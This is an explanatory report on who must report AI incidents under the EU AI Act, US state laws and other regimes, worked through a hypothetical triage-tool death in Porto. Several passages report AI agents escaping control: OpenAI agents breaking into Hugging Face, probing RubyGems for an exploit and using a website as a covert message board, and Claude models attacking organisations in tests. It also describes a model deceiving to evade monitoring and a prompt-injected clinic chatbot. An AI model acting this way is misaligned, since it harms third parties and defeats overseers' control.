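The builder must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspecting a link is enough. The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days are maximums, so a builder that is sure of the cause on day three should not wait until day ten. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later, according to the text of the law on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page.

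The builder must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. This supports the advice to copy everything before changing anything. It doesn't oblige the builder to leave a dangerous system running, because the builder doesn't have to wait for permission after informing the authorities.

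The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. It must also notify the Commission immediately.

Article 26(5) sets out the deployer's reporting duties. A deployer, such as a hospital, that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the builder first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the builder doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the hospital takes over the builder's duties. That could be awkward, because the hospital would have to analyse software it did not write and whose internals it has never seen.

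The hospital must inform the Lisbon company and the Portuguese authority, and the Lisbon company must inform the authority. The law does not require either of them to inform the model provider, and the draft form has no field for the provider. The form has fields for a serial number, a batch number and a firmware version. Its box marked "Model" is next to the catalogue number box and evidently means the product's model. A careful builder could mention the language model and its version in the free-text description.

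### How the model provider reports

The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate other models. The leading models qualify. If a builder chooses a small model, the model's provider may have no reporting duty.

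The law requires providers of these models to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for models. The European Commission's draft refers providers to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* for details. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can more easily show that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

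Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents and takes into account that a model provider won't find most of them in its own traffic. Signatories are expected to look at police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also have to help application builders, users and others report incidents to the signatory or to the authorities, by telling them which channels exist.

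This search works best for harm that becomes news. When a toy alarms parents or a chatbot user commits a crime, reporters usually ask which company made the model. A death in a hospital may never reach a newspaper, and if it does, the article will probably name the hospital rather than the model. Even in the Kumma case, where reporters focused on that question, news reports disagreed about which model ran the bear after its return. The channels for builders help only if a builder wants to use them.

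The time limits in Commitment 9 largely follow those in Article 73, with an extra category for cyberattacks.

| Result of the incident | Article 73: application builder | Commitment 9: model provider's first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
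| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. Under the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

The deadlines in the two columns start at different times. The builder's starts when it becomes aware of the serious incident, while the model provider's starts when it becomes aware that its model was involved in one. So if a model provider reads about a death in Porto but does not know which model the hospital's software uses, its deadline has not started to run.

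After the first report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps the documentation it gathers about known incidents for at least five years, but this retention period doesn't cover the ordinary API log of an exchange that nobody has complained about.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A signatory's first report has to contain the items that Commitment 9 lists:

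- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model, and the available material on its involvement
- the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities

Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguard that failed. They also add patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. For a death in a hospital, the model provider could describe its own model in detail, but it would have to learn about the harm, the victim and most of the chain of events from the hospital and the builder. The Code allows for this, since a signatory reports to the best of its knowledge and records what it doesn't yet know.

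### What the 2026 amendments left of Article 73

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it currently binds almost nobody because it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. Those rules are in Section 1 of the Act's Chapter III. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act to postpone Sections 1, 2 and 3 of that chapter, with the stated reason that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I. The postponement also covers the deployer's duty in Article 26(5), which is in Section 3.

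A triage tool on sale today is outside Article 73 and may remain so for years. A lawyer for an injured patient could argue that Annex III is already law and clearly covers triage tools, but this argument is weak because the list becomes a legal category only through Article 6. The amended Article 111(2) weakens it further. Apart from the Act's bans on certain practices, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

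One small part of the duty probably applies already, because Article 60 isn't in the postponed chapter. That article lets companies test Annex III systems on real people before launch, under certain conditions, and requires them to report any serious incident during the test under Article 73. A death in a field trial of a triage tool could therefore be reportable now, but the same death involving the finished product would not be.

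Article 55(1)(c) was not postponed. Until December 2027, the AI Act therefore requires the model provider, which is furthest from the harm, to report it, while the company closest to the harm does not have to unless another law applies.

The amendments also added Article 75(1a), which redirects Article 73 reports to the AI Office for systems that the office supervises directly, mainly those whose model and application come from one company or corporate group. A Lisbon company that builds on someone else's model still reports to national authorities.

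Under Article 73, the report goes to the country where the incident occurred, but under Article 75(1a), the AI Office must pass the information on to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company with a representative in Dublin sold its own recruitment software to a Portuguese employer, and the software rejected women on a large scale, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority. It could also inform the Portuguese authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to.

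For builders, the more useful amendment may be to Article 25(4), which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The builder of a high-risk system and its model provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act. A breach can now lead to a fine. Since the builder has to investigate serious incidents, it could reasonably ask for terms on preserving API records, identifying the exact model version and answering questions after a death. Article 25(4) does not require the builder to tell the model provider what happened to a patient. The duty to make a written agreement also does not apply until December 2027.

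### A death on 3 March 2028

Suppose the Lisbon company launches an emergency triage tool in January 2028. The tool reads a nurse's notes, calls an American model with systemic risk and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. On Friday 3 March, at a private hospital in Porto, it ranks a man with chest pain as non-urgent. He waits four hours and dies. Assume for now that the tool is not a medical device.

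| Date in 2028 | What happens | Effect on the reporting clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 3 March | The patient dies | None starts |
| Monday 13 March | The hospital's review connects the death with the tool's ranking | The hospital must inform the Lisbon company, within 24 hours under the draft guidance |
| Tuesday 14 March | The hospital informs the company and the authority | The company's ten days start |
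| Thursday 16 March | The company sends an incomplete first report | The authority has until 23 March to take measures |
| Friday 24 March | Nothing further | Last day on which the company could have reported |
| Sunday 2 April | A 30-day API log of the exchange expires | None |

No reporting deadline starts with the death itself. If the hospital's review had taken until June, the Lisbon company could still have reported on time that month, long after the model provider had deleted its copy of the exchange.

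The company reports on 16 March, before its 24 March deadline, because it must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause. The hospital's message alone is probably enough to create that suspicion. The company should report even if the hospital's cardiologists estimate that immediate treatment would have given the man a 40% chance of survival, and it should include that estimate in its analysis. The company might argue that its tool did not cause the death, because he would more likely than not have died anyway. But a suspicion is a much lower standard than a probability above one half. Under the draft, the question is also whether the system caused the harm as it actually occurred, and without the delay the man might have lived longer, even if only for a few days.

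Article 73 is unclear about when the ten-day reporting limit starts. The limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This probably means that the hospital's awareness counts only if the hospital has to file the report itself, and the draft guidance mentions only the provider's awareness when it explains the limit. On a stricter reading, the ten days began with the hospital's review on 13 March and ended on 23 March, one day earlier than on the likelier reading. If the hospital had waited a week before telling the company, the stricter reading would have left the company only three days to report.

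The American model provider received the nurse's notes on 3 March and sent back a ranking. Its classifiers classified the notes as ordinary clinical text. Neither the hospital nor the Lisbon company has to tell the model provider about the death. The Portuguese authority must notify the Commission, which includes the AI Office, so officials in Brussels could learn of the death before the model provider does. They might not know which model was involved, because the form has no field for it.

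If the Lisbon company tells the model provider on Monday 20 March that a patient has died and that it suspects the model's answer played a part, a provider that has signed the Code would have until 30 March to send its first report. But the company might say only that it needs the record of one API call for an internal review. Its lawyers may well prefer this because it reveals less that could be used in a later lawsuit. The provider would send the record and close the ticket without knowing that anyone had died. Its ten-day reporting period would never start, and it would have broken no rule. Other hospitals would continue to use the same model for the same purpose.

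Two changes to the facts could mean that the death would not have to be reported under Article 73. The more likely one is that the tool counts as a medical device, as software that helps decide on a patient's treatment often does. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only on breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The Lisbon company would instead report the death to the Portuguese medicines agency, Infarmed, under the EU's medical device rules. The deadline is also ten days, so little in the table would change except the recipient. The model provider has no duty under those rules either, unless it is the device's manufacturer.

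The launch date also matters. If the company had put the tool on the market in October 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since 2 December, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would not apply to it. At a public hospital, this grace period would probably end on 2 August 2030, when providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply. It is unclear whether switching to a newer language model counts as a significant design change. The switch might alter the tool's rankings more than anything the Lisbon company did itself, which is a good argument for counting it. But if it counts, a builder that wanted to avoid the new rules would have a reason to stay on an old model, even if the new one were safer.

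### Talking toys

The European Commission's draft lists toys among the products whose AI is subject to Article 73, but a companion toy like Kumma could fall outside the article. AI in a toy is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product law also requires an outside body to assess the toy. Many toy makers can instead follow recognised standards and assess their own products.

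Under the amended Article 6, AI that serves only convenience or user assistance, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. A chatbot that tells stories seems to fit that description. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, and a toy bear that explains to a child how to light a match arguably meets that test. FoloToy could reasonably have argued for either classification.

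Even if the bear were high-risk, its maker's duties would begin only in August 2028, and PIRG's findings would not have required a report because they showed no actual harm to a child. Under Article 73, a toy maker that received the same test results in 2029 could correct the fault without telling any authority.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies have so far had to apply only the model provider's duty, and the early cases involved developers' own agents getting out of control. OpenAI reported the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. It did not formally report an earlier episode in May, when, according to independent researchers, its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems and looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that a Commission spokesperson had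 confirmed the absence of a formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws. It also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an event must be. The inference is fair, though it is based on only three cases. If nobody suffered serious harm on RubyGems or the German website, the wording of Article 3(49) arguably supports OpenAI. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

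The Commission soon stopped relying on voluntary reports. It gained enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used these powers that month to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests.

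In November the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Complete incident reports would have answered at least the first two questions, so the Commission either lacked such reports or did not trust them to be complete. None of the questions Uuk describes concerns harm in an application that a customer built.

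By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. It may first have to show that the Act applies, because the Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

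## Who must report in the United States and other countries

An American model provider that reports an incident to Brussels may also have to report it to its own state government. Congress has passed no general law on AI incident reporting, so the American reporting duties come from California, New York and Illinois. All three states put the duty on the company that trained the model, and one patient's injury would almost never meet their thresholds. Vietnam's law covers far smaller harms and gives duties to everyone from the model developer to the end user. Most other countries where builders make such applications have no AI incident reporting duty and rely on older laws on data, medical devices, products and cyberattacks.

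### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. Its incident-reporting duty falls on *frontier developers*, defined in the statute (reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) as those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that threshold, so a provider could have to report in the EU but not in California.

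The Lisbon company and the clinic in Porto are not frontier developers and have no duty under the Act. A builder that fine-tunes someone else's model probably isn't a frontier developer either, because the definition refers to the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident*, which can take four forms:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
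- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

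Bad medical advice does not fall into any of these categories, no matter how many patients follow it. The Act does not define "loss of control", and a lawyer might argue that the term covers a single injury, but a model that answers a patient's question wrongly is still performing the task its developer built it for. The Act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially to the harm. If the builder's software had removed the warning from a careful answer, the model provider could rely on that exclusion.

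In California, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. Nobody else has to tell the developer about an incident, so a provider that sees only API traffic may never discover it, in which case the 15 days never start. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must provide regular updates and a root cause analysis.

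### The public channel and the confidentiality of reports

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports. Its page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Under the statute, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model.

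The patient's daughter in Porto could apparently use the portal, since the Act does not restrict it to Californians. But she would have to explain why her mother's heart attack meets a definition written for weapons and runaway models, and she may not know which company's model gave the advice. The office could also decline to review her report, although it must review those from developers.

California exempts developers' reports from its public records law. The office or the state's attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. The list does not include foreign authorities, so a Portuguese regulator would probably have to ask the developer for the report or hope that the federal government passes it on. The Legislature justified this secrecy by saying that publication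 could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive for stolen weights, but less so for a fault that other developers could fix if they knew about it.

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. If there have been only one or two, the office may find it hard to give much detail without identifying the developer.

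The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue). Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, has the same four kinds of incident and the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's SB 53 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The original version differed more from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

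The main change is the deadline. A frontier developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its own determination. If it learns enough on a Friday evening, it must report by Monday evening, while California would allow another 12 days. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same.

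Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, but the office may send them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. This wording is looser than California's list and might allow the office to send a report to a foreign regulator. Fines for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

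*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, which mentions incident reports about modified frontier models. Many builders adapt the models they buy, but the amended Act has no special rule for modified models. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company is responsible for the harm, which in an API case would often be the builder.

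Illinois passed SB 315 a few months later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 6 July 2026 as the signing date and 1 January 2027 as the effective date, with many of the duties starting in 2028. The reporting duty appears to begin in 2027, because that section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no later start date. The same four kinds of incident trigger a report. The developer must report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Both offices must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. An earlier version of the bill set the same maximum fines as New York and, like New York, applied them only to large developers.

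### Harm abroad under the three state laws

None of the three laws requires the harm to happen in the state that receives the report. California's SB 53 has no clause on location. New York's Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the victim is. Illinois has no such limit in its reporting section, although a large developer must register with the state before it operates a frontier model there. If an American model helped someone make a weapon that killed 51 people in Portugal, its developer would probably have to report to all three states.

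The same duty formally applies to a developer based in Paris or Beijing, but California would find it much harder to enforce against a company with no business in the state. Registration rules in New York and Illinois help somewhat, because they require large developers to name three contacts who can take questions from the authorities. The contacts don't have to live in the state, so this is weaker than requiring a local representative.

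All three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. None of them allows this for foreign rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not replace one to California.

No application builder has to report under any of these laws unless it also trains frontier models. California's closest equivalent for builders is SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must report annually how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not individual incidents. The law excludes ordinary customer service bots.

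### Vietnam: duties from the developer to the user

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025) took effect on 1 March 2026. An event counts as a serious incident if an AI system in operation does significant damage or is "likely to cause" it. The damage can be to people's lives, health or human rights, to the environment or property, or to public order and cybersecurity. Disrupting information systems that matter for national security also counts. The words "likely to cause" seem to include some near misses, which the EU's definition leaves out.

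The law gives duties to developers, providers, deployers and users. A *developer* builds or trains all or part of a model or system and directly controls its methods, data or parameters. This definition fits a model provider well. A *provider* puts an AI system on the market under its own name, as an application builder does. After a serious incident, developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users (on paper, even a patient who has just had a heart attack) must record the incident, give prompt notice of it and help with the response.

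A Vietnamese government decree in force since 1 May adds the reporting deadlines. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and within five working days for other serious ones. A follow-up report is due within 15 days. Companies must also preserve the relevant logs and data. The rules cover AI systems in every risk class. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) noted that earlier drafts were stricter.

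For a clinic in Hanoi whose chatbot runs on an American model, these rules are better than the EU's in two respects. The builder must report a single serious injury now, rather than from December 2027, and it must save its evidence. But the law does not expressly require the builder to inform the model developer. It is also unclear which deadline applies to a company that is only a developer, since Tilleke & Gibbins describes the deadlines as duties of providers and deployers.

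The law covers foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam. An American company that sells API access to a builder in Hanoi is arguably covered, though it might respond that its activities take place in the United States. The requirement to have someone in the country is narrower and applies to foreign providers of high-risk systems. They need a legal contact point in Vietnam and, if the system requires outside certification, a commercial presence or an authorised representative. Because "provider" means the company whose name is on the system, a foreign developer would not normally have this duty when its model runs in a product sold under a Vietnamese company's brand.

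The government consulted on more detailed local-presence rules in February 2026 but left them out of the final decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in Decree No. 2026/ND-CP*. Tilleke & Gibbins consider the application to cross-border services uncertain. The official list of high-risk systems, in force since 15 August, also includes few systems like the clinic's. Morrison Foerster counts 46 entries, of which 31 concern transport and two concern healthcare.

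The law requires incident reports to go through a national AI portal, which the government had not launched by early June. Tilleke & Gibbins found no formal alternative at that point, so a company with a 72-hour deadline had no obvious place to send its report.

### South Korea: reports on safety measures

South Korea began enforcing its AI Basic Act on 22 January 2026. It was the first country to set formal safety requirements for the most powerful models, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). Companies that run such models may have to adopt a risk management plan and user protection measures and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The threshold in the draft rules is generally 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, with additional risk-based criteria. Baker Botts' *South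 Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists incident management among the subjects the draft covers.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a model provider must be able to show that it has a system for handling incidents. The Act does not create a general duty to notify the ministry whenever an AI product injures someone. It distinguishes AI developers from businesses that use AI in their products. A builder in Seoul that only calls an American model is a business that uses AI. A builder that changes the model substantially may count as a developer, because "develop" includes some modifications as well as original creation, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

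South Korea is much clearer than Vietnam about foreign companies. The Act covers AI systems abroad if they affect users or the market in Korea. A foreign AI business without an address there must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these thresholds, listed by the International Trade Administration, a US government agency:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
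- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct something. The biggest American model providers easily meet the revenue thresholds, so those without a Korean office need a representative even if Korean patients reach their models only through other companies' chatbots. The ministry can then question the representative after an injury, although the Act's maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000.

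### China, Japan, India, Brazil and Singapore

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI services have required a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must act against the user, keep records and report that too. The measures expressly include companies that offer generative AI through an API, which few other laws mention. But these duties apply only to illegal content or use, and a mistaken answer about chest pain isn't obviously illegal.

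The Chinese measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked. The measures do not require a foreign provider to name a representative, but China's personal information law requires many foreign companies that handle data on people in China to do so. The issue seldom arises for OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither offers its API directly in mainland China.

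Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no incident reporting duty, no fines and no requirement for a local representative. It calls for businesses to cooperate with the government, which can study cases where AI has infringed people's rights and give guidance. In November 2025, India chose guidelines over a general AI statute. The guidelines recommend a national AI incident database and encourage voluntary reports. Singapore also relies on voluntary guidance, and its 2024 framework for generative AI recommends that companies set up incident reporting. FoloToy, the Singapore company behind the Kumma bear, had no AI-specific duty to tell its own government what PIRG had found.

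Brazil came closer to requiring incident reports with Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would require developers, distributors and deployers of AI to notify the authorities of serious incidents, including those that endanger life or physical integrity, and would let the regulator set the deadline. A 2025 law on protecting children online requires the companies it covers to keep a legal representative in Brazil, which could affect the maker of a talking toy.

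### Laws on data, devices, products and cyberattacks

In most of these countries, the first law that applies to an AI incident does not mention AI. Data protection law is the most widespread example. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that controls the data (the controller) must notify its regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A company that processes the data on the controller's behalf must tell the controller without undue delay. If hackers steal API logs from the model provider, the provider must therefore warn its customer, and the warning passes down the chain to the clinic. No AI law described here requires a warning to pass from the clinic up to the model provider.

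The deadlines elsewhere are similar. South Korea allows 72 hours, and Brazil three working days. Singapore allows three calendar days after a company decides a breach is notifiable. Japan expects a first report within about three to five days. From May 2027, India's 2025 data protection rules are due to require a detailed report within 72 hours. These laws cover lost, stolen or exposed data, so they treat it as a breach when a chatbot shows one patient another's test results, but not when it gives harmful advice.

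Under US medical device law, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The limit is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent a serious danger to the public. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, so the rule covers near misses that the EU AI Act does not. Hospitals must file their own reports within ten working days.

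The FDA's rules also cover cross-border incidents better than the AI laws do. A manufacturer that sells a device in the United States must report injuries the device causes abroad, and a foreign manufacturer must appoint a U.S. agent. But the rules apply only if the chatbot is a medical device, which depends largely on its intended use. A company that markets its product as a booking assistant may not be covered, even if patients regularly ask it about chest pain. The model provider normally has no duty to report either, because it supplies a general-purpose component rather than the device.

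Product safety law suits physical goods such as Kumma, the talking bear. In the United States, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that creates a substantial hazard, or may pose an unreasonable risk of serious injury. They must report even if nobody has been hurt. A bear that explains how to light a match might meet that test, though what a product says is an unfamiliar kind of defect. Japan gives manufacturers and importers ten days to report a serious product accident. Importers are useful to regulators when the manufacturer is abroad, but a chatbot on a website has no importer.

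The shortest deadlines are in cybersecurity law. India's 2022 directions from CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, require companies to report listed incidents within six hours of noticing or hearing about them. The list includes attacks and suspicious activity that affect AI systems and applications. Suppose someone hides instructions in a leaflet that a Bengaluru clinic's chatbot retrieves, and the chatbot starts giving patients false advice. The chatbot's builder would have six hours to report the attack after noticing it, and so would the model provider if it noticed the attack itself. If the advice was wrong because the model made a mistake, there would probably be no duty to report it under these rules, since there was no attack.

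CERT-In also requires companies to keep system logs for 180 days, six times as long as API logs are usually kept, although the directions do not explicitly require these to include prompts and responses. Under its guidance, the rules apply to foreign companies that serve users in India, and these companies must name a contact person. China has even stricter deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report them within one hour, and most other network operators within four.

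### One injury under each regime

The table includes the EU's two duties for comparison. "Builder" and "model provider" mean the same as in the rest of the report, even where a law uses different terms.

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Reach over a foreign model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Builder of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days; mostly from December 2027 | National market surveillance authority | None, unless it also provides the system |
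| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Yes; needs an EU representative |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Cal OES; a suitable authority if imminent | No limit in the text; hard to enforce |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 if imminent; from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if imminent | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
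| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 if imminent; from January 2027 | Emergency agency and attorney general; a suitable authority if imminent | No limit in the reporting section |
| Vietnam, AI law | Model provider, builder, deployer and user | Actual or likely significant damage | 72 hours or five working days for builders and deployers | Authorities, through the national portal | Probably, if active in Vietnam; representative only for some high-risk systems |
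| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operator of a high-performance model | Reports on safety measures, not on each injury | Set by ministry rules | Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes; representative above the thresholds |
| China, generative AI measures | Provider of a public service, including through an API | Illegal content or illegal use | Promptly | Competent authorities | Authorities can block the service |
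| Brazil, Senate bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Serious incident | Left to the regulator | Competent authority | Not in force when the Senate passed it |
| Japan and Singapore, AI rules | Nobody | None | None | None | No representative |
| India, CERT-In directions | Any company affected | Listed cyber incident, including attacks on AI | 6 hours | CERT-In | Yes, if it serves users in India; needs a contact |
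| EU, GDPR | Data controller; processor tells the controller | Personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Often, as a processor |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturer; hospital | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days or five working days; ten working days for hospitals | FDA; manufacturer | Only if it makes the device |
| US product safety law | Maker, importer, distributor or retailer | Possible substantial hazard or serious risk | 24 hours | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Only if it makes or sells the product |

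Suppose the Lisbon company sells its chatbot to clinics in all these places. In each place, one patient with chest pain follows the chatbot's advice and waits two days, then spends a week in hospital before recovering.

California, New York and Illinois would require no report, because nobody stole the weights, lost control of the model or built a weapon. China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have no AI rule that clearly covers the injury, and India's six-hour rule would apply only if an attack had caused the advice. In the EU, the builder would have no duty under Article 73 today. The Commission's draft guidance counts a hospital stay as serious harm, so the model provider might have a duty under Article 55, but only after someone tells it about the patient.

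Vietnam is the only country in the table whose AI law now clearly requires the builder and the clinic to report the injury. In many of the others, medical device rules could require a report if the chatbot counts as a device. Whether it does may depend on how the Lisbon company described its product, so official records could differ greatly for two patients with the same injury from the same model.

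If the chatbot had instead shown the patient in Porto someone else's test results and injured nobody, the clinic would probably have had to notify the Portuguese data protection authority within 72 hours.

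## What model providers publish about misuse and incidents

Few laws require anyone to report AI harm, and most reports that regulators receive stay confidential. The public therefore depends largely on what model providers choose to publish: descriptions of malicious campaigns, and counts of banned accounts, child-safety reports and government requests for user data. Nearly all of this concerns deliberate misuse, and none of it would include a patient who followed bad advice from a clinic's chatbot.

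### Reports on malicious campaigns

In a campaign report, a company describes a group that used its models for crime, propaganda or spying, and explains its response. OpenAI published several in 2026. In February, it released *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), whose case studies are mainly about scams and covert influence operations. In June, it described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers a report from October.

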